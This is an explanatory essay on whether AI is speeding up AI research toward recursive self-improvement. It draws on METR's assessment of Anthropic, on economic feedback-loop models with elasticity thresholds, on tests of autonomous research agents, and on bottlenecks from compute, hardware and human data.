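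The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. But Anthropic had set a warning threshold at a doubling of the pace, so it mattered whether the company put its own figure above or below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

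Many forecasters changed their minds after the November assessment. The AI Futures Project now expects very capable AI five months sooner than it did before, and named METR's findings as its biggest new piece of evidence, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he had thought, but only moderately changed his estimate of how likely an intelligence explosion is to follow.

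In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi was surprised mainly that others were surprised. He notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR had been doubtful because new methods become harder to find and progress also depends on compute. That initial doubt makes METR somewhat less likely to have read its preferred answer into ambiguous data, but it isn't a substitute for publishing the data.

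McCandlish promised that Anthropic would share its own analysis "in the coming weeks". On 24 November, the reading list in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) included a TechCrunch story headlined "Anthropic warns that it's very close to RSI capability" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). In an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI can't yet build its successor without human involvement but may be able to in the near future, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a sarcastic account of the essay.

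### Why a share of the code is not a share of progress

The companies' own figures mostly measure how much work AI does, which can rise much faster than progress does. In the best-known example, Anthropic reported in its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its systems in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The post describes a progression from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code for people to copy, to agents that edit whole files, to today's agents, which can run code and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic gives no date for the last stage, "closing the loop", in which models would build and train their successors.

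Suppose an engineer still writes 200 lines of code a week, as before, but an AI system now adds 800 lines of extra tests, charts and internal tools. AI writes 80 per cent of the code, but it hasn't replaced any of the engineer's work. Some of the extra code will be useful, but a one-line change to how a model learns can matter more than a thousand lines that display the results.

Programming is also only one part of an experiment. Suppose an experiment takes one day to program and three days to run on the company's chips. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster, the experiment takes about 3.1 days instead of 4, so it finishes only 30 per cent faster. Researchers can use the saved time to prepare more experiments, but those experiments also need chips.

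The share of code written by AI can also understate AI's contribution to research. If a model's advice leads a researcher to drop a hopeless experiment, it may save a week of computing time without adding any code.

Anthropic has since tried to measure research more directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. The figure also doesn't account for what the work achieves. If cheap agents take on many minor projects that nobody would have bothered with before, the share led by AI rises even if important projects are done as before.

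OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, so if agents succeeded at 70 out of 100 such tasks, they would have finished fewer than 35 without help.

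Employees' estimates are much higher than any measured speed-up. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff voted with emoji on how much faster AI made them. In October the average answer for the best internal model was about 12 times, double the answer for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered without much thought and only about their own work. In May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and coarse questions. In that survey, Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

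Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be true. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, better methods have to contribute three. Researchers must therefore improve methods three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
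2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so progress on methods grows with the square root of labour. To go two to three times as fast with the same compute, a company needs four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs still more labour to maintain its pace. Cotra's rough estimate is that AI must now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten.

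The result is close to the answers in the Slack polls, though Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. It depends heavily on the second step. Improving methods three times as fast would take about 5 times the labour if labour mattered twice as much as compute, but 27 times if compute mattered twice as much as labour. The calculation also assumes that AI caused most of the speed-up, which METR found hardest to establish. It shows that the two figures can be consistent, but isn't separate evidence for either.

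### When agents do the research alone

Most evidence that AI can do research without people comes from tasks with a fixed score. In one published example, agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model. A-Evolve-Training also worked towards a score, on a public leaderboard. It came close to the best human entry, which is impressive for an unsupervised system, but it didn't beat that entry, and people had defined the task.

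Researchers usually have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The researchers who wrote the paper, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agents' work.

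Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents using two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each paper, they gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. The agents did all of the engineering without human help. The papers they wrote received overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and the original authors clearly rejected both.

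The two agents began with ideas much like those in the original papers. They tested these ideas on small datasets that they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, and treated the failures as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterward. They finished with hours left and more than half of their money unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

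The agents also sent their drafts to other AI systems for review, and in dozens of rounds the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents needed to run a better experiment, but they mostly responded by adding caveats to the text.

The test was small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, and saw nearly all of the same failures, which makes it less likely that the first agent software caused them. But Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and the unreleased models that METR studied are also stronger than Opus 4.8. The results therefore provide little evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

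Some AI-written papers have passed review. In 2025, AI Scientist-v2 produced three manuscripts for a conference workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. A single acceptance is weak evidence, partly because reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. Papers are also cheap to generate, and someone who submits 20 poor ones, each with a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

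These results are consistent with METR's assessment. METR found that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and agents that can do the engineering but choose poor experiments would be very useful to researchers who can choose good ones. But the results make it harder to predict full automation from the recent speed-up, because a company can get a lot faster by automating engineering while still depending on people for judgement.

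Company data on everyday work are another reason for caution. On METR's benchmark tasks, the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long it would take a person, has grown very quickly. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on that trend with OpenAI and Google's published data on real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly than the forecasts imply, and the gap was widening.

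Naam's explanation is that benchmark tasks need a clear pass or fail, so they leave out much of the messiness of real work. This fits METR's own warning about well-specified tasks. METR also finds it increasingly hard to keep its tests useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising quickly in public models and becoming harder to measure.

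Data from real work is also biased, because people choose which tasks to give to AI. As models improve, employees may hand over harder and vaguer tasks of the same length. The success rate could then stay the same even though the models had become much better. A benchmark avoids this problem by keeping its tasks fixed.

Naam's figures also come from different companies than METR's. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because it hasn't released records of real tasks as detailed as OpenAI's. So outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's models show the same gap between benchmarks and everyday research.

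## When would AI-driven progress speed up on its own, and when would it fade?

METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before during a year when the company was also hiring people and buying chips. Its progress might slow down again if that growth stopped. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without growth in researchers, compute or any other outside input. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for a more extreme case, in which capability would become infinite within a finite time. They model the feedback loop step by step and then compare the model with the available data.

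### Research without help from AI

In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the pace of discovery depends on how many people do research and on how much they have already discovered. Past discoveries can help by providing new tools, but they can also make further progress harder by using up the easy ideas.

In AI, the stock of discoveries is algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute a given capability takes. In seven years, better methods have cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of about 700.

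Suppose a 1 per cent rise in efficiency speeds up discovery by 0.4 per cent when the number of researchers stays the same. Economists call this an elasticity of 0.4. After efficiency doubles, the researchers add 2^0.4, or about 1.32, times as much efficiency each year as before. But to double it again in the same time, they would have to add twice as much. The next doubling therefore takes about 1.5 times as long.

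With an elasticity of 1, every doubling would take the same time, and with a higher elasticity, each doubling would be quicker than the last. Economists have found values well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which have grown steadily only by putting more and more effort into research. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find values below 1 when AI doesn't help with the research.

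### What AI adds

When AI does help, better methods make models more capable, and more capable models find better methods sooner. To get the strength of this loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along it. If 1 per cent more efficiency makes models 0.8 per cent more capable, and each per cent of capability speeds up discovery by 0.5 per cent, the loop adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The acceleration is self-sustaining if

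direct elasticity + (effect of capability on discovery × effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

With these invented values, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so progress fades. If each 1 per cent gain in capability sped up discovery by 0.9 per cent, the total would be 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12, and progress would accelerate. The table shows how long each later doubling of efficiency would take if the first took one year and nobody added researchers or chips.

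| Total elasticity | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (no help from AI) | 5.3 years | 42 years | Fades |
| 0.8 | 1.7 years | 3.5 years | Fades |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | Steady |
| 1.12 | 9 months | 6 months | Accelerates |

AI's help can greatly speed up progress without producing a runaway. At a total of 0.8, the tenth doubling takes 3.5 years instead of 42, but progress is still slowing down.

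If the elasticities total 1.12, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 12.5 years. No real technology can double infinitely many times, so the elasticities would have to fall at some point. They could also change before then, so a total above 1 this year may not stay above 1 next year.

Delays also matter, as they did in Fermi's reactor. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar loop using three quantities: how much a more capable AI raises research productivity, how quickly further improvement gets harder, and how long an improvement takes to speed up research.

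### How strong is the loop today?

To apply the condition to real models, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, while the staff and chips that go into research have also roughly tripled. In the long run, then, 1 per cent more research effort has brought about 1 per cent more efficiency.
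2. Across Epoch's data, 1 per cent more training compute goes with about 0.065 more points on the index. If better methods work like extra compute, one more point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency.
3. One more point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 per cent, or it won't bring about another point as large as itself.

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

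The actual return is the least certain part. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, but by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

The leading models gain roughly 15 points a year. If each point made research 15 per cent more productive, 15 points would make it about 8 times as productive. At 9 per cent a point, it would become 3.6 times as productive. Even with a gain that large, the next 15 points would come more slowly than the last unless the company also added people or chips.

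Even 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a real fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff gave up AI but got four hours of work done in every hour, including in meetings. The post calls that very unlikely. Labour is also only part of research. If quadrupling labour roughly doubles research effort, as a formula discussed below implies, the return falls to about 5 per cent a point.

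But an average can hide a recent rise. Suppose the first 10 of the 16 points made research 1.5 times as productive, and the last 6 raised that to 4 times. The average gain is still 9 per cent per point, but each of the last 6 points raised productivity by about 18 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

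The threshold is uncertain too. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has estimated that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. With research inputs still tripling, that would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and a return of 9 per cent would already be enough. His estimate seems too optimistic, because growth that fast, on top of the usual growth in training compute, would have added about 25 points a year to the index. The threshold could also be higher, because research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs grew fivefold a year and efficiency still tripled, the threshold would be about 23 per cent.

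### How a speed-up can be real and still fade

Dividing the estimated return of 9 per cent by the threshold of 15 gives 0.6, which corresponds to k in Yudkowsky's reactor comparison. If a new chip or a human idea adds one point, the improved AI adds another 0.6, then 0.36, and so on. The total gain levels off at 2.5 points.

The same sum applies to the pace of progress. If companies keep adding staff and chips at a steady rate, a loop with a strength of 0.6 eventually makes progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without it. A loop needs a strength of only 0.5 to keep the pace doubled. So AI could have caused all of the speed-up at Anthropic, and the speed-up could last for years, even if the loop is far too weak to run on its own. In that case, progress would slow once the company stopped adding people and chips.

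Many older technologies have also helped produce more of themselves, as Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* points out. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the rails for new railways. The essay, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, calls this weak recursion. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor. The essay finds ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion, because people still seem to specify most of the tasks.

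A loop can pass the threshold while people are still involved. In the model, whether it does depends on how much research speeds up with each gain in capability. If AI made a team of human researchers 20 per cent more productive with every point of capability it gained, the acceleration would sustain itself even if those researchers chose every experiment. Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration, since ideas could get harder to find faster than the machines improved.

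### Has newer evidence changed the estimate?

Nobody seems to have repeated the 15 and 9 per cent calculation since METR's assessment in November 2026, but some newer figures allow a rough check.

Cotra estimated that AI was multiplying researchers' labour by about ten. She assumed that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so this would multiply research effort by about 3.2. Over the same 16 points, that is an increase of about 7 per cent per point, or less if the unreleased models scored higher than Opus 4.8.

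The Slack polls, though weak evidence, suggest a similar conclusion. Employees' reported gain doubled in the few months between Claude Mythos 5 and Anthropic's best internal model in October. If labour counts for slightly more than half of research effort, doubling labour multiplies effort by about 1.5. That increase would reach 15 per cent per point only if the newer model scored less than 3 points higher, and models normally gain more than that in a few months.

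Research compute complicates the picture. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in methods is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and compute for experiments both quadruple, progress in methods becomes four times as fast, whereas quadrupling labour alone would make it only 2.1 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers speed up has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that counting this compute brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50 per cent, compared with METR's guess of about 80. METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, which is separate from the compute used for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, the loop is weaker than METR's figure suggests, because part of the gain came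 from paying for more compute.

Other readers drew the opposite conclusion. Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. thezvi writes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a simple extrapolation. Both add that this is only one possibility. The extrapolation holds only if each new model raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. One year of faster progress is consistent with that, but equally consistent with a loop with a strength of 0.5. If outside inputs grow steadily, the pace of progress would level off at a higher speed with a weaker loop and keep rising with a stronger one.

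The writer Ramez Naam thinks the threshold is much further away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, an essay from September 2026, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of only about 1.7. That factor would rise to 3 if the return were 5 per cent a point instead of 9, so much of the disagreement may come from how much productivity each side thinks AI has added.

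Companies could narrow this range by publishing more. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND Corporation paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), found no systematic reporting on how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or on how many improvements come from AI's ideas. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on AI's share of research and on how companies divide their compute. Those figures would help, but the model also requires each input's share of research spending. An easier option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

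### The work that AI can't do

A feedback loop that is strong today could weaken as AI speeds up some parts of research but not others. Anthropic's engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a note on its researchers' productivity, METR (2026) explains that the value of extra code depends on how easily it can replace the other things a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues.

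If code and all the other work matter equally, research output in the simplest economic formula, Cobb-Douglas, is the square root of their product. With the other work unchanged, 8 times as much code gives 2.8 times as much research. If every project instead needed code and other work in fixed proportions, 8 times as much code would add nothing until people did more of the other work. Economists use a more general formula for the cases in between.

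When people must do some of the work, the total speedup is also limited. If they must do a tenth of it at their usual speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, however good AI gets at the rest. As research approached this limit, each further improvement in AI would add less speed.

The limit would disappear if AI took over the last tenth of the work. A loop could therefore weaken for a while, then become much stronger once AI learned to do that work. The missing skill is usually thought to be research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying. In Anthropic's own comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. The comparison tested separate decisions, which are easier than directing a project for months. Sarma and colleagues found no publicly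 disclosed system that sets its own research agenda.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimated that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If a company had ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips, many of the researchers would have to wait to run their experiments.

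How much this matters depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments. In Greenblatt's formula it partly can, so ten times the labour with the same compute makes progress 3.5 times as fast. If each idea needed a fixed amount of compute, extra labour would soon add nothing. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative price of compute and labour to estimate how easily AI companies can replace compute with labour, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could test this by giving research teams random amounts of compute and labour, though that would be expensive.

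METR tentatively found no significant bottleneck in the next year. This only partly addresses the concern about bottlenecks, because the finding is about a company whose supply of compute is growing fast, and a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue with a fixed supply.

Some methods may also be useful only in larger models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements in pretraining methods had cut the compute needed by about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of efficiency A and T. With A = 50 and T = 100, capability is 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 leaves it at 10,000. In this case, an AI researcher with a fixed amount of compute could keep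 inventing more efficient methods, but they would stop raising capability once A reached T.

Researchers may have found methods suited to large models simply because their companies kept building large models. An AI system with a fixed number of chips would have good reason to look for methods that work with that many chips, as university groups do now. Nobody knows how many such methods there are.

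### Temporary spurts

AI will probably speed up some parts of model development before others. For example, training might consist of two necessary steps that each use 50 units of compute, with AI able to improve only the second. If AI cuts the second step to 25 units and then to 12.5, the total falls from 100 to 75 and then to 62.5, but it can never go below 50. Progress would look rapid at first and then stall, and AI could at most double the overall efficiency of training.

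Some steps also have a limit. If the programs that carry out a model's arithmetic already use half of a chip's capacity, they can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, such as in making a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with designing new kinds of models, where a fair test takes a large training run.

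An experiment from July 2026 shows this pattern on a small scale. Cunningham and other researchers at METR had an AI agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of improvement. The agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agent's results come from a single run on one task.

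The result also bears on better ways of running models, which let a company operate more AI researchers on the same chips. This could push the total above the threshold even if the main loop fell short, but extra agents add little if they quickly use up the improvements they can find. A more capable model may be able to find improvements that its predecessor couldn't, in which case the levelling-off would come later with each generation. The experiment measured the effect of spending more on agents and didn't test better agents.

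### Faster at research, no better at anything else?

The basic model uses a single number for capability, but Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version that separates narrow capability, which helps AI find better algorithms, from broad capability, which makes it useful in the rest of the economy. The loop depends only on narrow capability, so AI could get better and better at shortening training runs while improving slowly at managing a hospital or settling a legal dispute.

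A narrow acceleration is most likely in fields where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics, games and much of coding. Naam expects superhuman AI in such fields because AI can practise there without limit and without waiting for people or the physical world. He doubts that this ability will carry over to other fields, pointing to the gap between how models perform on coding benchmarks and on OpenAI's own research. Even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time.

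METR's doubling at Anthropic also concerns well-specified tasks, so it could be an early case of narrow acceleration. Such acceleration could still spread if an AI system searching for better training methods found one that lets models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while in use, because that would help with almost everything. But such a method is harder to test than a faster piece of code, so finding one is the kind of research where AI currently helps least. Some broad abilities may also depend on data that no algorithm can supply, as the next section discusses.

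### Money and chips

In the model so far, the supply of chips is fixed. In practice, better AI brings in more revenue, which companies spend on chips and data for the next AI system. This second loop doesn't require AI to do any research.

The strengths of the two loops add together. If the research loop has a strength of 0.6, as in the estimate above, and spending on compute and data contributes another 0.5, the total is 1.1 and progress would accelerate, although neither loop could sustain that alone. The 0.5 is invented, and Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the real figure.

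In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year and that Anthropic is now spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Much of the money AI companies spend comes from investors rather than customers. Investors can pay for chips before a model earns anything, which speeds up the loop, but they can also lose confidence and stop investing.

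This loop is slower than the research loop because companies have to raise the money, order the chips and build the data centres. It is also limited by the size of the economy. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling, in four years it would be about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of what the United States now produces. AI would have to make the whole economy much larger to support spending on that scale. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

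### The objection from hardware and testing

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, calls the idea "nonsense". In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he says that a system can't recursively improve itself unless it can also improve its training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world. He also notes that computer systems that improve with feedback have existed for decades without running away.

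AI already helps to improve training, so that part of the objection is out of date. The point about hardware is also too strong. Progress could in principle accelerate on the same chips if AI kept improving the methods used to build better AI, and the 700-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 shows how much methods can improve. But companies achieved that fall while their supply of chips was growing enormously, and much of the research behind it needed the extra chips.

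Real-world testing is the harder problem. An AI system that works on training methods can test most of its ideas inside a data centre, where an experiment may take hours or weeks. A system that designs drugs or manages a factory has to wait for clinical trials or production runs, however fast it thinks. Bentley's objection is therefore much more convincing for broad capability than for the narrow capability the research loop requires.

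Each round could also become too expensive. The article describes a paper on how AI might build its own successors, in which researchers in China concede that the effort would be pointless if developing and testing the next model cost more than the improvement was worth. A company could reach that point while the loop was still technically working, and it would probably find out only after paying for several disappointing models.

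## Would a shortage of human data stop the acceleration?

An AI research loop could pass the threshold and still run short of material to learn from. Today's models learned about AI research from human papers, code and discussion, but humans won't have written about the methods that machines invent later. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that data shortages would slow an AI-driven acceleration but not stop it. Forethought would be surprised if the shortages made the acceleration take more than twice as long.

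The essay separates three kinds of shortage:

- Quantity: developers need more data of a kind they already have, such as more encyclopaedia articles.
- Quality: they need better examples of the same skills, such as an expert's worked solution in place of a student's.
- Coverage: they need examples of skills missing from the data. For instance, a dataset may contain finished financial models but no record of how anyone built one.

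Each could matter while AI is catching up with human researchers, during the acceleration, or when AI spreads through the rest of the economy. Forethought thinks a significant delay is plausible in the first phase. The limited supply of text already reduces the benefit of larger pretraining runs. AI systems have plenty of code to learn from, but little data showing how a good researcher chooses an experiment. If reinforcement learning keeps producing narrow skills, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of their work.

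People who work in AI also expect data to be a problem. Data came up as a limiting factor in five of the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that this work depends heavily on scarce human experts. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter doubts that software alone will ever produce an intelligence explosion. The reader argues that by the time AI automates research, companies will already have spent tens of billions of dollars on training environments, and the returns will be diminishing.

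During the acceleration, AI companies would have one big advantage because they own the workplace their AI has to master. They can see where the AI fails at research and make training data to fix the problem.

### Better software or better data?

Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of human data to fall short during the acceleration. Better algorithms reduce both the data and the compute needed for a given ability, and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments. But some of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from better data.

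*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, tried to separate the effects of better data and better training recipes. The experimenters trained small models on combinations of a representative recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

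Most of the datasets were selected from the same crawl of the web, and selection can improve a fixed collection only so far. Together, the improvements raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, a rate that doubles it every year and a half. Better recipes alone raised it 1.24-fold a year, which doubles it every 3.2 years.

Losing the data improvements could make a self-sustaining acceleration harder to reach, as well as causing a one-off slowdown. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, the threshold for such an acceleration rises when efficiency grows more slowly. If half of that growth came from sorting human text, and nothing replaced it, each extra point of capability would have to make research over 30 per cent more productive, instead of 15. Forethought accepts similar reasoning about compute, saying that if progress would be half as fast without growth in training compute, this could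 very plausibly prevent an explosion.

The experiment is too small to show that data's share is a half. Its largest runs used about four million times less compute than Llama 3.1-405B, and careful data selection may matter less for large models. It also left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, reaches a similar conclusion from experience in the field. But Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and others, who argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely. Ryan Greenblatt adds that automated researchers could speed up data selection too, because they can test different datasets by training models on them.

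### Better than the best human examples

The first of the two main obstacles Forethought identifies is the "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Once AI is better than the bankers, it will no longer be able to learn how to improve from their examples.

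If human data ran short, AI would have to construct better examples itself. It could spend a long time on a problem and train its successor on the result, so that the successor learns to solve such problems faster. It could also set problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, much as AlphaZero kept learning from games against itself after it had passed the best human players. Forethought expects both methods to work, but less efficiently than copying an expert.

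It also notes that data in many fields is already approaching the ceiling. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the obstacle may be small. But this would be weak evidence about other fields if those near the ceiling are mostly maths and coding, where programs can check many of the answers.

### Methods without a textbook

The second obstacle is that people will have written little about new methods when they first appear. Today's models can explain and use the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. They would be much worse at this if they had trained only on the original paper. If AI invents a replacement, the only text about it at first will be the AI's own description.

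A human researcher could learn a lot from that description, but language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime, according to Forethought. AI might therefore match people at using the methods it inherited but fall behind them when it has to use new ones it invented. Forethought calls what it takes to close this gap the "paradigm tax".

A company could teach its models a new method by having AI write a large and varied set of examples of the method in use. EntiGraph already does something similar for small collections of documents. The company could instead skip promising methods that are too expensive to teach, but that would slow progress too.

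Forethought thinks AI will eventually learn new methods better than people do, because thousands of copies can practise at once. One reader who replied to Forethought's essay doubts that the acceleration can get that far. Good research taste has to keep up with a changing field, so AI may need to learn from about as few examples as people do before progress can accelerate without more compute. If so, developers can't count on the acceleration to make AI that efficient.

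### Does the handicap stay the same?

Forethought's central claim is that both obstacles make every stage harder by about the same proportion. In its example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the obstacles, these stages would take six months and one and a half months, so the second is still shorter than the first.

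The table tests this with four stages that would otherwise take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months.

| Handicap at each stage | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Always 1.5 times | 18 months | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 1.5, 3, 6, then 12 times | 18 months | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 1.5, 3, 6, then 6 times | 18 months | 18 | 18 | 9 |

A constant handicap would not stop the acceleration. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, it slows discovery by a fixed proportion but leaves the elasticities unchanged. If the handicap doubles at every stage, the acceleration disappears, but returns if the handicap stops growing.

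Forethought's example, in which each stage takes half as long as the last, also makes the acceleration look much harder to stop than it would be if the loop had barely passed the threshold. In the previous section's example, with a total elasticity of 1.12, each doubling of efficiency took only about 8 per cent less time than the last. A handicap that grew by 9 per cent with each doubling would be enough to cancel that speed-up.

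Forethought argues that the handicap is constant because no stage above the ceiling can use human examples, so their absence can't hurt the second stage more than the first. But this doesn't show that replacing them stays equally difficult. More advanced work may be harder to check, especially where no program can check it. The paradigm tax could also build up. The first new method may resemble older ones that people have written about, while the third may depend on two others that only AI has described. The tax would then grow until human writing was of little use, as in the last row of the table.

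The handicap could also shrink if each generation of AI got better at producing data or needed less of it. In a footnote, Forethought describes a case where passing the ceiling speeds up the acceleration. If data has been getting harder to improve each year as companies approach the ceiling, past progress already reflects that growing difficulty. Progress would then be faster than the old trend predicts if the difficulty stopped growing above the ceiling. Forethought considers a single jump in difficulty more likely, but the essay has no measurements that show which case is correct.

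Companies could find out whether a shortage of human data cancels the acceleration by tracking how much compute and expert time they use on data for each gain in capability. If it did, those amounts would rise faster than AI raises research productivity, first in fields where models already outperform the experts.

Researchers could also test the paradigm tax directly by removing all writing about an existing method from a model's training data. They could then measure how much training the model needs to learn the method from the original paper and synthetic examples, and do the same for a later method that builds on the first. If the later method needs much more training, the tax accumulates.

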